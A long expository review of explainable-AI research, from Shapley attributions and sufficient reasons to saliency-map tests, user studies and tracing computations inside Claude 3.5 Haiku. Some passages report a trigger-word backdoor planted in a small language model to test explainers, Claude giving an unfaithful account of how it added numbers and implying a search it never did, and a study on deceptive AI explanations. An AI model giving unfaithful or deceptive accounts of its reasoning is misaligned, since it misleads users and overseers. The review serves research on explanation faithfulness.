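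One option is to draw the missing values from the whole population, regardless of the fixed values. The scores are then 0.084 for missed payments, 0.414 for debt and zero for the district. The other option is to draw them only from people who share the fixed values. Fixing the district then amounts to fixing the debt, so each scores 0.201, and missed payments score 0.096. According to *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), only the first option guarantees a score of zero for an input that the model doesn't use.

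Kumar and colleagues show that each option has a serious drawback. Under the second, removing the district from the inputs would bring the score for debt back to 0.414, although the model would make exactly the same predictions. Two people checking the model for discrimination could get different figures just because they listed different inputs. The first option requires the model's predictions for indebted people from other districts, who don't exist. A large model's predictions for such people may be arbitrary, because it was never fitted to any, but these predictions still affect the scores.

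Which option is better depends on what the user wants to find out. A regulator who suspects that a lender is avoiding a neighbourhood may want a positive score for the district, because it shows that the model treats residents differently even if addresses are not among its inputs. Someone who wants to know what caused the output needs the score of zero. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that leaving out an input should mean intervening on it, which supports the first option. The theory behind SHAP describes the second option, while parts of the software compute the first as an approximation, and they conclude that the theory is mistaken and the software's approximation is correct.

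Overlapping inputs also make rankings unstable when a bank retrains its model. If debt and district are nearly interchangeable, one training run may produce a model that relies mostly on debt, and another an equally accurate model that relies mostly on district. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of inputs can be faithful, stable and complete in such circumstances. A faithful ranking has to put debt first for one model and district first for the other, so it can't be the same for both, as stability requires. The only way to avoid this conflict is to leave the two inputs unranked, which makes the ranking incomplete. A bank that explains decisions made by one fixed model can give up stability without much loss, but it then can't present the ranking as a finding about what makes borrowers default.

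### Sufficient reasons

Joao Marques-Silva and Xuanxiang Huang want to replace these scores with explanations that follow logically from the model. Their 2023 paper, *Explainability is NOT a Game*, defines an abductive explanation, which other researchers call a sufficient reason, as a set of facts about a case that guarantees the decision whatever the other inputs are. The set must contain no unnecessary facts. A contrastive explanation is a smallest set of facts that one could change to get a different decision.

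For the refused applicant, neither missed payments nor high debt alone guarantees a refusal, so the only sufficient reason contains both. Each fact is also a contrastive explanation by itself and matches one of the two counterfactuals. Every sufficient reason contains at least one fact from every contrastive explanation, and would not if any of its facts were removed. A program that has found all explanations of one kind can therefore derive all those of the other.

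This gives a strict definition of relevance. A fact is relevant if it belongs to at least one sufficient reason. For example, suppose a bank approves a loan for an applicant who has high debt but no missed payments. The bank would approve anyone without missed payments, so her debt is irrelevant. Yet her debt gets a nonzero Shapley score. If the output is 1 for refusal and 0 for approval, and she is compared with a population in which all four combinations of debt level and payment history are equally common, her lack of missed payments scores −0.375 and her high debt scores +0.125.

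Marques-Silva and Huang counted such mismatches in all 65,534 non-constant functions of four yes-or-no inputs. In over 99% of the functions, an irrelevant input got a nonzero score in at least one case, and in about 62% an irrelevant input outranked a relevant one in at least one case. Each function covers 16 cases, and the problem is less common when cases are counted individually. An irrelevant input outranked a relevant one in about 10% of cases and ranked first in fewer than 0.2%. Most of these functions don't resemble anything a bank or hospital would use. However, *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant inputs can outrank relevant ones with any number of yes-or-no inputs.

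*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives a more troubling case. A model has two inputs that can each be 0 or 1, and the task is to explain why it outputs 1 when both inputs are 1.

| First input | Second input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 or 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |

The first input alone guarantees the output, and changing the second would make no difference. But if all four combinations are equally common, the Shapley score is zero for the first input and 0.25 for the second. Setting the first input to 1 raises the average output by 0.25 when the second is unknown and lowers it by 0.25 when the second is known to be 1, so the two effects cancel. Reading the zero as "not important" would be wrong, because the first input is the only one that mattered in this case. Létoffé and colleagues also constructed models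 with continuously varying output that have the same defect, so it isn't limited to tables like this one.

Their remedy keeps Shapley's formula but changes v, so that a group of inputs is worth 1 if it guarantees the output and 0 otherwise. In the table, the first input now gets 1 and the second gets 0. The refused loan applicant's two problems get 0.5 each, without any baseline, because only the two together guarantee the refusal. The new scores are less detailed, since they no longer show that missed payments add more to the predicted risk than debt does.

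The logical guarantee can require a lot of computation. For decision trees and several other types of model, the time a program needs to find one sufficient reason grows moderately with the size of the problem. For others the task is computationally hard, and researchers have to translate the model into logic and run a general-purpose solver. Létoffé and colleagues accept that for complex models even checking whether a set of facts is sufficient takes too long, so their software checks only a sample of cases, such as the training data. The guarantee then covers only that sample and may not hold for a new applicant. A full guarantee must hold for every possible combination of the other inputs, including absurd ones, so a sufficient reason for a large model may contain too many facts for anyone to use.

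### What a score can answer

Defenders of Shapley scores can reply that logical relevance differs from average influence. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) rejects this objection, arguing that it is hard to imagine what else the scores could mean without misleading people. It also quotes early advocates of the method, who promised a score of zero for any feature with "no influence on the prediction".

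That promise is ambiguous. The approved applicant's debt has no influence once her clean payment record is known, but it does have an influence before then, and the score of 0.125 averages the two situations. Shapley's formula guarantees a zero only for inputs that make no difference in any situation. Both sides have their mathematics right, and the critics' strongest point is that readers usually want to know what mattered in the case at hand.

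The scores have a clear meaning when a model adds up its inputs. Kumar and colleagues show that each score is then the input's coefficient multiplied by the difference between the person's value and the population average. Without the product term, the loan formula would be 0.1 + 0.2m + 0.1d. Compared with the population, missed payments would score 0.2 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.04 and debt 0.1 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.09. Compared with someone who has neither, they would score 0.2 and 0.1. The choice of comparison can therefore reverse the order of the scores even in the simplest kind of model, but a reader who knows the averages can still work out from the scores what any change would do, which isn't possible with the product term.

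In *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024) compare explanations with figures such as averages and p-values, which summarise something complicated and which even scientists often misread. They think a summary is safe to use only if it is clear which ordinary question it answers. Counterfactuals meet this condition because they answer "What would need to change to get a different prediction?" for one person. Feature attributions mostly don't, because the methods give very different answers to "Which features are important?" and so can't all be measuring the same thing.

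Sarpong and Commey draw a milder conclusion from the same disagreement. They hold that every attribution method depends on assumptions, and that it usually makes no sense to ask which of two conflicting scores is correct until those assumptions are stated. They propose a ten-item checklist for reporting them. In the loan example, "Debt contributed 0.414 to the difference between your risk and the average risk in this population" is a true and complete statement, while "Debt was the main reason" is not. But reporting the assumptions doesn't make a score answer a different question. Even with a full description of the population, an applicant can't work out from the 0.414 what to do next.

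Létoffé and colleagues go much further, and want researchers to reassess the most significant conclusions in the many publications that relied on SHAP. The case is strong where researchers took a score near zero to mean that a factor had no effect, as in the cancer study. It is weaker where the model was close to additive and the researchers stated their baseline.

Another 2026 proposal is to supply the missing information along with the explanation. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a 32-year-old with 4,000 dollars in her account, whose bank refuses her a loan and advises her to raise the balance to 14,000. She plans to save for two years, assuming that a balance above 14,000 would also be enough and that being two years older won't matter. The bank's counterfactual explanation supports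 neither assumption, and both could be false if the model is complicated.

Their explanation card would list the conditions under which the advice holds. They produced one for a decision tree trained on German credit records. The advice on it is for an applicant to open a savings account and put 100 marks in it. This still holds if she saves more, as long as she doesn't open a checking account. Her housing makes no difference, but a change of job might. In the loan example, a card could list the absence of high debt as a sufficient reason for approval, whatever the applicant's payment record. For a large network, the bank would first have to find the range over which its advice holds, which again takes a lot of computation because many combinations of inputs must be checked.

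## Controlled tests of explanation tools and their users

Nobody can check an explanation of a network with millions of parameters against its formula, as anyone can with the loan model. Researchers therefore have to test explanation tools by setting up cases in which they already know part of the right answer. Other researchers measure whether explanations help users predict a model's output, catch its mistakes or make better decisions with it.

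### Scrambling the network

Many feature attribution methods for images produce a saliency map, which highlights the pixels with the highest scores. The maps often look convincing because they trace the bird or dog that the network has recognised, but this proves little about how the network reached its decision. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) showed that an edge detector, a simple filter that outlines the objects in any picture, produces very similar images without using a network.

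One test of saliency maps replaces a trained network's parameters with random numbers, starting with the layer nearest the output and working backwards. This destroys what the network learned, so a map that depends on that learning should change. Maps from GradCAM and from the plain gradient, which is the slope of the output with respect to each pixel, did change. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative slopes on the way back through the network, produced the same maps however much of the network was random.

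With integrated gradients, the positive and negative scores became jumbled almost at once, but the outline of the bird was still visible after the researchers had scrambled many layers. The method multiplies slopes by pixel values, so parts of the picture remain in the map. Someone who saw only the map could easily mistake it for an explanation of a working network.

In a second test, the researchers shuffled the labels of the training pictures and trained networks until they had memorised over 95% of the shuffled labels. These networks did no better than guessing on new pictures. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of each handwritten digit, as if the network had used the digit's shape to reach its answer.

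A tool meant for finding faults in models has a serious defect if it fails such a check, but passing proves much less, since a tool that drew random dots would pass too. The result also depends on the pictures, because almost any map will highlight the object if a picture contains a single object on an empty background. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures with more than one object, only one of which determined the label. Guided Backpropagation then passed, as did the plain gradient. Researchers still use the check on new designs, for example in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025).

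### Planting a misleading cue

A more demanding test checks whether a tool can find a particular fault. Experimenters add a cue to the training data that goes with the right answer but has nothing to do with the task, then confirm that the model relies on it. In a simple case from *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models* (2025), researchers added coughs to all the recordings of happy speech. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the model's score for picking out happy speech rose from 0.761 to 0.943. The researchers therefore knew that a good explanation should point to the coughs.

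The best-known study of this kind is *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, by Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022). They trained networks to estimate children's stage of development from hand X-rays, after adding a hospital's tag to every X-ray of a child who had not reached puberty. In other versions, the cue was a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. They counted a network as relying on a cue if adding it to other images changed the network's answer to the group paired with that cue more than 85% of the time. The figure was under 10% for the normal networks they trained for comparison.

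The tools found the tag when the investigators knew about it and looked at tagged X-rays. The researchers compared each map with an ideal one that highlights only the tag, on a scale where 1 means identical, and four attribution methods scored between 0.65 and 0.81. But the maps also highlighted the tag for networks that ignored it, with scores between 0.46 and 0.61. In a parallel experiment with dog photographs, the plain gradient matched the ideal map slightly better for a network that ignored the tag (0.76) than for one that relied on it (0.71). None of the methods reliably revealed the blur, even to someone looking for it.

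An investigator who doesn't suspect a tag will probably inspect ordinary X-rays, which have no tag for the maps to highlight. The maps of these images gave no clear sign that anything was wrong. The researchers also tested TCAV, which measures how much a network's output depends on a concept that the user defines with examples. It detected the tag and the stripes and gave fewer false alarms, but only someone who already suspects a hospital tag would think to supply examples of one.

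*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) concluded, more hopefully, that some tools may be effective at detecting unknown cues. It also compared explanations of models that rely on a cue with explanations of models that don't. A hospital with only one model can't make that comparison.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Among people who had not been warned about possible false cues, the median rating of the defective classifier was 3 with each of three explanation tools and 4 without any. Among those who had been warned, only the TCAV group gave it a median of 2. That group rated the sound classifier 3, one point lower than the unwarned TCAV group did, so the warning may have made people more suspicious in general.

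A planted cue tests faithfulness only for that cue. The experimenters know that the network uses the tag, but they don't know how it weighs the shapes of the bones, so they can't tell whether the rest of the map is right.

### Whether a bright spot means a learned cue

Explanation tools owe part of their reputation to a 2019 study in which a saliency map showed that a classifier recognised horses by a photographer's watermark. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, asked whether the tool would have highlighted the watermark even if the classifier had not relied on it. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs using 4,800 pictures of each. In one version of the data, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a translucent watermark. In a second, half of each had it, so it carried no information about the animal, and in a third, no pictures had it.

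The networks trained on the first version learned to use the watermark. They scored 0.92 on similar pictures, on the same scale as the cough experiment, but only 0.79 when watermarks were equally common on cats and dogs. The researchers applied five attribution methods to all the networks. Pixels in the watermarked area typically received about twice the average importance, whichever version the network had learned from. The presence of a watermark in the test picture explained 45% to 67% of the variation in this figure, depending on the method, while whether the watermark had been informative during training explained only 2% to 3%. The watermarked area's scores were highest for networks that had never seen a watermark.

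In another experiment, the researchers stored the same pictures with high numbers for dark pixels instead of bright ones. The networks performed as well as before, but two of the methods now gave the watermarked area less importance than the same area without a watermark. An explanation of what a network has learned should not depend on how brightness is stored.

High scores are not always a mistake when the watermark is uninformative. The networks trained without watermarks did somewhat worse on pictures that had them (0.87 instead of 0.90 when half of the pictures were marked), so the watermark affected some of their outputs. Clark and colleagues add that a network trained on the second version may need to detect the watermark to discount it. They also ignored whether scores were positive or negative, which may have discarded useful information. But their results undermine the inference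 that a model has learned to rely on the watermark because the watermark scores highly. The drop from 0.92 to 0.79 is much better evidence of reliance, and anyone can measure it without an explanation tool by changing how often the watermark appears.

That requires knowing which feature to change, and maps can still suggest candidates. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) notes that models with such faults are common in medicine and presents maps and counterfactual images as ways to find the features a model relies on.

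Newer tests vary the cue. *Hide and Seek* (2026) uses classifiers trained on eleven datasets, in which between 0% and 100% of the images contain a coloured block. It measures how much each classifier depends on the block and checks whether a tool's scores change accordingly. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes a benchmark with three kinds of cue, each at three strengths: a coloured square in the corner, a type of background and a tint. The tint is hard to show on any map of locations because it covers the whole image.

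### Networks built by hand

A planted cue reveals one thing about a trained network, but Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *XAI-Units*, built small networks whose entire workings they knew. Each network isolates one kind of behaviour, such as adding up inputs or letting one input cancel another. As an example of cancelling, a normal temperature is reassuring unless the patient has just taken a drug that lowers fever.

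All the methods did well on the network that only adds up its inputs. On the network where one input can cancel another, the error was 0.055 for a method that estimates Shapley values by sampling, 0.175 for integrated gradients and 0.470 for KernelSHAP, a common version of SHAP. When one input cancels another, the slopes become zero, so methods that rely on slopes give both inputs a score of zero. On networks trained to behave in the same way, integrated gradients did about as well as sampling.

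The benchmark also exposed a bug in a widely used software library. DeepLIFT, another attribution method, had an average error of 62.9 on a network where it should have had none, because the library applied one step of the calculation in the wrong place. The error fell to zero when the researchers fixed the bug. People who use such a library can't easily notice a mistake like this in their own work, since they don't know what the scores should be.

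Lee and colleagues trained a small language model to give a fixed response whenever a certain trigger word appeared in the request. They then measured what share of the importance each explanation method assigned to that word.

| Method | Share assigned to the trigger word |
|---|---|
| Removing one word at a time | 1.00 |
| Shapley values by sampling | 0.67 |
| LIME | 0.37 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.14 |
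| Integrated gradients | 0.04 |

Removing words works perfectly here because only one word matters, but it works less well when inputs interact, as they do in the loan example. These figures come from a version of the model that responded to the trigger very reliably. With a less reliable version, no method assigned more than 0.08 to the word.

Researchers have to decide what the correct scores are, even in a network built by hand. Lee and colleagues mostly did so by setting inputs to a reference value, usually zero, and recording the effect. The correct scores therefore depend on the choice of baseline, and a method can be marked down for correctly measuring something else. Lee and colleagues don't present their results as a definitive ranking, and they accept that tools may perform differently on real models.

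### When tools disagree

Outside the laboratory, people usually have no correct explanation to check a tool's output against, but they can compare one tool with another. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American companies. Twenty-two almost always used several tools on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the tools disagree. The data scientists didn't mind different numbers, since the tools use different scales, but they expected the tools to rank the same inputs highest, in the same order and with the same signs.

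The researchers turned these expectations into measures. Feature agreement is the share of top inputs that two explanations have in common, and rank agreement is the share that also have the same position in both. In the loan example, changing the baseline swapped the Shapley scores of missed payments and debt. The two explanations list the same two facts in opposite order, so their feature agreement is 1 and their rank agreement is 0.

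The researchers applied six explanation methods to data on defendants, loan applicants, news articles and photographs. For news articles, most pairs of methods had a rank agreement below 0.1 on the eleven most important words. For photographs, LIME and KernelSHAP ranked large regions in nearly the same order (a correlation of 0.90), while integrated gradients and a similar method showed almost no correlation for individual pixels (0.001). Methods tended to disagree more when there were more inputs, and they disagreed at least as much for neural networks as for simpler models.

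The researchers also showed pairs of explanations to about 25 people, roughly half of them from universities. When the explanations disagreed, participants chose KernelSHAP 67% of the time it was offered and Gradient × Input 7% of the time. A third of their reasons concerned the method's theory or how recently it was published, and 32% were that one explanation fitted their intuition better. Choosing by intuition favours the more plausible explanation and makes it harder to discover that a model is doing something unexpected. Of the fourteen participants who had met such disagreements in their own work, only 14% mentioned using a measure of faithfulness to resolve them.

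The study had no known correct explanations to check the tools against, so it can't show which tools were wrong. Two methods may disagree because they answer different questions, as Bordt and colleagues argued. Agreement doesn't prove much either. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree about them. This would spare users confusion but wouldn't show that the shared explanation was faithful to the model. People can also deliberately make explanation tools give misleading results.

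### Whether people can use a model they can read

The readable models Rudin argues for avoid all these difficulties, since a short formula is its own faithful explanation. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested what people gain from such a formula. In four experiments, 3,800 participants estimated the prices of apartments in New York with the help of a model. Some saw a formula with two inputs, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and others saw a formula with eight. The remaining groups were told which inputs the model used but not how it combined them. Everyone in an experiment saw the same apartments and predicted prices, so only the presentation could make a difference.

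People who saw the short formula were clearly better at guessing what the model would predict. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw an opaque model with eight inputs, even in the first experiment, where they reported slightly more confidence in the model. Following the predictions would have improved their estimates.

The most surprising result was that people who could see the model's formula corrected a large error less than people who couldn't. The formula added 350,000 dollars for every bathroom, so it greatly overvalued a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. A second experiment with lower prices had the same result. In the third, participants wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model, and the difference disappeared. In the fourth, it also disappeared among participants who received a warning that the apartment was unusual. The researchers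 conclude that the extra numbers probably distracted people from the odd combination of rooms.

Unfaithful explanations can't account for this, because the formula was the model. The participants were members of the public doing an unfamiliar task for a few dollars, and Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues caution that experts or other kinds of model might give different results. The researchers found the unusual apartments by reading the formula and noticing how much it added for a bathroom. A readable model can therefore help people search for faults, even if it doesn't help them while they are judging one case after another.

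Readable models also become harder to use as they grow. In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) asked 1,000 people to work out what simple models would predict and how a small change in the input would affect the result. Their answers were less accurate for models that required more operations.

### Better decisions or more agreement

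Many studies had found that people make better decisions when an AI explains its advice. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that in nearly all of these studies the AI was much more accurate than the people, and more accurate alone than when people used its advice. In one study, people detected fake hotel reviews with 51% accuracy on their own and 75% with the AI's help, while the AI alone reached 87%. Anything that made people agree with such an AI more often would have raised their accuracy, even if it didn't improve their understanding.

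Bansal and colleagues chose cases where people and the AI were about equally good. They recruited 1,626 people to judge whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or to answer logic questions from a law school entrance test. Some participants saw the AI's answer and how confident it was. Others also saw an explanation, either words that LIME had picked out in the review or text prepared by one of the researchers.

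For beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence did better than either, at 89%, and those who also saw an explanation reached 88%. Explanations made no significant difference for logic questions or book reviews either. For beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's answer raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong. Book reviews didn't show this pattern, perhaps because people could easily see the AI's mistakes there.

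The researchers also tried explaining the second most likely answer when the AI was unsure. People agreed with the AI less often in those cases, as intended, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly.

A researcher prepared some of the explanations, choosing a short, convincing phrase to support each answer about a review and writing an argument for every option in the logic questions, including the wrong ones. These explanations were not based on the AI's calculations, so any match with them was accidental. Yet 70% of participants who saw such explanations for beer reviews found the AI's assistance useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its confidence. The researcher's explanations would have ranked first in a study based on participants' opinions. Plausible but false explanations can do well in user studies, even those that measure accuracy, if the AI is usually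 right.

The experiment was limited to tasks that took between a few seconds and a minute, and participants already had a confidence score, which is useful in itself. It also did not measure whether explanations help people to challenge a decision or to find out what they could change.

### Explanations with nothing in them

If explanations work partly by persuading people, even an empty one may have an effect. In a 1978 experiment by the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues, someone asked to go ahead of people waiting to use a photocopier. When the person gave no reason, 60% agreed. Adding the empty reason "because I have to make copies" raised this to 93%, about the same as claiming to be in a hurry. The empty reason made no difference when the person had twenty pages to copy instead of five. Malin Eiband and colleagues tested the idea in 2019 with an app that recommended meals. Their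 30 participants reported similar levels of trust whether the app's explanations were real or empty, though the study was too small to rule out a moderate difference.

Explanations can also make falsehoods more convincing. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing* (2024) found that people were more convinced by deceptive systems that gave explanations than by honest ones, and that such deceptive systems can strengthen belief in misinformation.

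Trust is often the first thing people expect from an explanation. For *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI*, Mansi, Kim and Riedl (2026) interviewed nine doctors and five teachers about what they would do with information from an AI system. The interviews yielded 60 different actions, including calling a pharmacist and talking to a student's family. One doctor, considering a list of the variables a model had used, struggled to name an action and said, "I think I would trust the application more." The interviews do not show whether explanations would improve the participants' decisions.

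### What helps people to catch mistakes

Language models now explain their answers in fluent prose, and *Adjust for Trust* (2025) notes that people tend to believe long, plausible explanations without checking their accuracy or logic. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) describes a controlled experiment in which 308 participants answered factual questions with a model's help. Explanations made participants rely more on the model's answers, both right and wrong. They relied less on wrong answers when the model also gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself, both of which give a reader something to check.

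However, people have to be willing to check. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of fact-checking, participants who trusted the AI more followed its advice more often (a correlation of 0.43) and used the underlying evidence less (−0.29). One participant wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". These correlations don't show that lowering trust would make people check more. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites earlier evidence that people also examine an AI's reasoning less closely when they agree with its conclusion. A loan officer who already plans to refuse an application may therefore be less likely to notice a bad explanation for refusing it.

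A 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues found that people working with an AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) reanalysed these experiments and found that participants in most of them never found out whether their decisions had been right. Experiments that gave this feedback tended to have better joint results. Explanations were associated with good joint performance mainly when participants also received feedback, which lets people learn when to trust an explanation.

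The experiments with feedback may have differed from the rest in other ways, so the comparison doesn't prove that feedback was the cause. Feedback also isn't always enough. Bansal and colleagues told participants after every answer whether it was correct, and explanations still gave no benefit beyond that of the confidence score. In lending, feedback on refusals is hard to provide because the bank never learns whether those applicants would have repaid.

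## Studies that trace a model's internal computation

Feature attributions and counterfactual explanations connect a model's output to its input and skip the steps in between. Those steps can matter, because two lenders may make the same decisions using different risk estimates and thresholds. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to recover the steps from a network's activations and parameters. They can read every number, but must work out which numbers belong together and what they represent.

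### Why a neuron seems to have several jobs

Neurons are the simple units that make up a network's layers. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) describes the neurons of language models as typically polysemantic, meaning that each one performs several seemingly unrelated functions. A well-known polysemantic neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. This makes it hard to explain a model by labeling its neurons one by one, as people could if each neuron responded to only one thing, such as high debt among a lending model's applicants.

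The usual explanation has been superposition. A network may need to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so it gives each concept a pattern across several neurons instead of a neuron of its own. Suppose a lending network has two neurons for three concepts:

| Concept | First neuron | Second neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 1 | 0 |
| High debt | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Short job history | −0.5 | −0.87 |

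The next layer detects a concept by multiplying the two activations by the numbers in that concept's row, adding the results and setting any negative total to zero. An applicant whose only problem is high debt produces the activations −0.5 and 0.87. The total is then 1 for high debt and −0.5 for each of the other concepts, so the next layer correctly detects only high debt. But someone who looked only at the first neuron would find that it responds to all three concepts.

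Superposition works best for concepts that rarely occur together. For an applicant with both missed payments and high debt, the patterns add up to 0.5 and 0.87, and each of the two concepts scores only 0.5. If all three concepts apply, the patterns cancel out and the applicant looks like someone with none of these problems.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a second model that tries to undo this packing. Researchers train it on a large collection of the network's activations. It rewrites each list of activations x as a sum of learned patterns d₁, d₂ and so on, in amounts f₁, f₂ and so on that can't be negative. Training minimises

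‖x − Σ fᵢdᵢ‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first part of the formula measures how far the rewritten activations are from the real ones. The second part is a penalty that grows with the amounts, so the autoencoder learns to describe each case with only a few patterns.

In the lending network, one unit of the missed-payments pattern plus one unit of the high-debt pattern gives activations of exactly 0.5 and 0.87. Two units of each plus one unit of the short-job-history pattern would give the same activations, because equal amounts of all three patterns cancel out. The penalty favours the first description, which is correct. It can't reveal when an applicant has all three problems, because that applicant's activations are both zero.

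People or other models then label each learned component by reading the texts that activate it most. Anthropic researchers extracted components from a one-layer language model in 2023 and from the much larger Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024, according to the *Transformer Circuits Thread*, a collection of the company's interpretability papers. But a list of active components doesn't show how they combine, which is the problem Chalmers raised about "kill" and "humans".

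### Following a computation from input to output

Lindsey and colleagues trace how components affect one another in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024. They use a relative of the sparse autoencoder, with 30 million components, that imitates what the neurons do to their inputs instead of only describing the activations at one point. They replace the neurons with it to get a "replacement model" that is easier to read.

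For each prompt, the researchers add correction terms wherever the replacement model differs from the original. They also copy the original's attention patterns, which determine how information moves from one word to another. Then they calculate how much each component contributes to later components and to the output, discard small contributions, and group components with related labels by hand. The resulting diagram is called an attribution graph.

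The researchers prompted Claude for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, components for Dallas activate components for Texas, which combine with components for "capital" to produce "Austin". The graph also shows a more direct path from Dallas to Austin. Because the graph describes the replacement model, the researchers tested it on the original model. When they suppressed the Texas components and activated those for California, Claude answered "Sacramento".

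A medical example comes closer to a reason in the ordinary sense. The researchers described a woman 30 weeks pregnant with abdominal pain, a headache and high blood pressure, and asked Claude which other symptom to check for. Claude suggested visual disturbances. In the graph, the components for pregnancy and high blood pressure activate components for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that the prompt never mentions, and these activate components for its other symptoms. When the researchers suppressed the preeclampsia components, Claude suggested asking about decreased appetite, a symptom of gallbladder trouble, which was the other diagnosis in the graph.

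Sometimes the graph differs from the reason Claude gives. When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, Claude apologised that it could not find a definitive record of him, which implied that it had searched. The graph suggests that components for "can't answer" are active by default in any conversation and that components for familiar names suppress them. Batkin's name was unknown, so they stayed active. When the researchers activated the components for known answers, Claude named a seemingly random sport. But activating the components for unknown names did not make it refuse to answer about the basketball player Michael Jordan, so the graph was missing part of the mechanism.

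The researchers estimate that their graphs give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and the examples they published are successes. Even those graphs cover a small fraction of what the model does. The graphs treat attention patterns as given, so they can't explain why information moved where it did. The interventions often needed unnaturally strong activations, in one case six times the normal level. The way the researchers intervene also guarantees some of the agreement between a graph and an intervention, so they regard changes in the model's output as the best evidence.

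### How Claude adds 36 and 59

The graph for 36 + 59 contains two main paths. In the path that estimates the size of the sum, a component for adding something near 36 to something near 60 activates another for sums near 92. In the path that finds the last digit, a component that responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9 activates another for sums that end in 5. Together, the two paths give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

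When the researchers asked Claude how it had got 95, it said it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens, which is the method children learn at school. The researchers also traced the answer in this longer conversation and found the same components as before. They think Claude learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, while its method of adding developed separately as training adjusted its parameters, so the explanation didn't have to match the method.

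Claude's account is plausible but mostly unfaithful. It is right that the network looks up the result of 6 + 9, but the researchers found no sign of carrying. The graph is incomplete, so there could be a carrying step somewhere else. Still, the two paths are enough to produce the answer, and independent evidence supports the path that finds the last digit.

The component for 6 + 9 is also active in texts that don't look like arithmetic. In one, Claude had to complete a citation from volume 36 of a journal whose first volume appeared in 1960, so the year was 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the component with one for two numbers ending in 9, Claude predicted 1998 instead. Since 9 + 9 ends in 8, the change had the effect that the label implied, even in an unfamiliar setting.

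### Neurons as reasons of measurable strength

Labels like "the sum ends in 5" depend on someone's judgement. *Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons* (Hornischer and Leitgeb, 2025) proposes a way to calculate what a neuron supports and how strongly. It presents this method as a first step towards interpreting models in terms of propositions, as Chalmers called for.

They run the network on a set of cases and record one neuron's activation in each. This list, x₁ to xₙ, is the neuron's reasons vector. Each case k also has a prior probability bₖ of being the actual one. Taking the neuron into account changes that probability to

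b′ₖ = bₖ · exp(xₖ) / Σⱼ bⱼ · exp(xⱼ)

A proposition is the set of cases in which it is true, so its probability is the sum of theirs. The strength with which the neuron supports a proposition A is half the logarithm of the factor by which its odds change:

strength = ½ · ln( [b′(A) / b′(not A)] / [b(A) / b(not A)] )

Suppose a neuron has the activations 2, 1, −1 and −2 for four equally likely loan applicants, of whom the first two defaulted. The odds of default start at 1. They become

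(e² + e¹) / (e⁻¹ + e⁻²) = 10.11 / 0.503 = e³

or about 20, which raises the probability of default from 50% to 95%. Half the logarithm of e³ is 1.5, so the neuron supports "this applicant defaulted" with a strength of 1.5.

The same neuron can support other propositions. If the first and third applicants live in a certain district, the neuron supports "this applicant lives in the district" with a strength of 0.5. Because the method gives each neuron a strength for every proposition, polysemantic neurons pose no special difficulty. The method interprets a group of neurons by adding their vectors.

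These are reasons for belief. A neuron that supports "this applicant will default" provides evidence about the applicant, but whether a bank should refuse such people is a separate question. The strength is also calculated from how the neuron's activations vary with facts about the cases, whether or not the rest of the network uses the neuron. It depends on the scale of the activations too. If they doubled and the next layer halved the weights it applies to them, every output would stay the same, but the strength would rise from 1.5 to 3.

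Hornischer and Leitgeb therefore intervened on a network to test whether the strengths identify neurons that matter. They used a small network that recognises handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy and calculated strengths from 1,024 images. For images of a given digit, they took the 20 neurons in one layer that most strongly opposed that digit and pushed their activations in the opposite direction. For every digit except 1, the network then no longer recognised the digit in any of the images.

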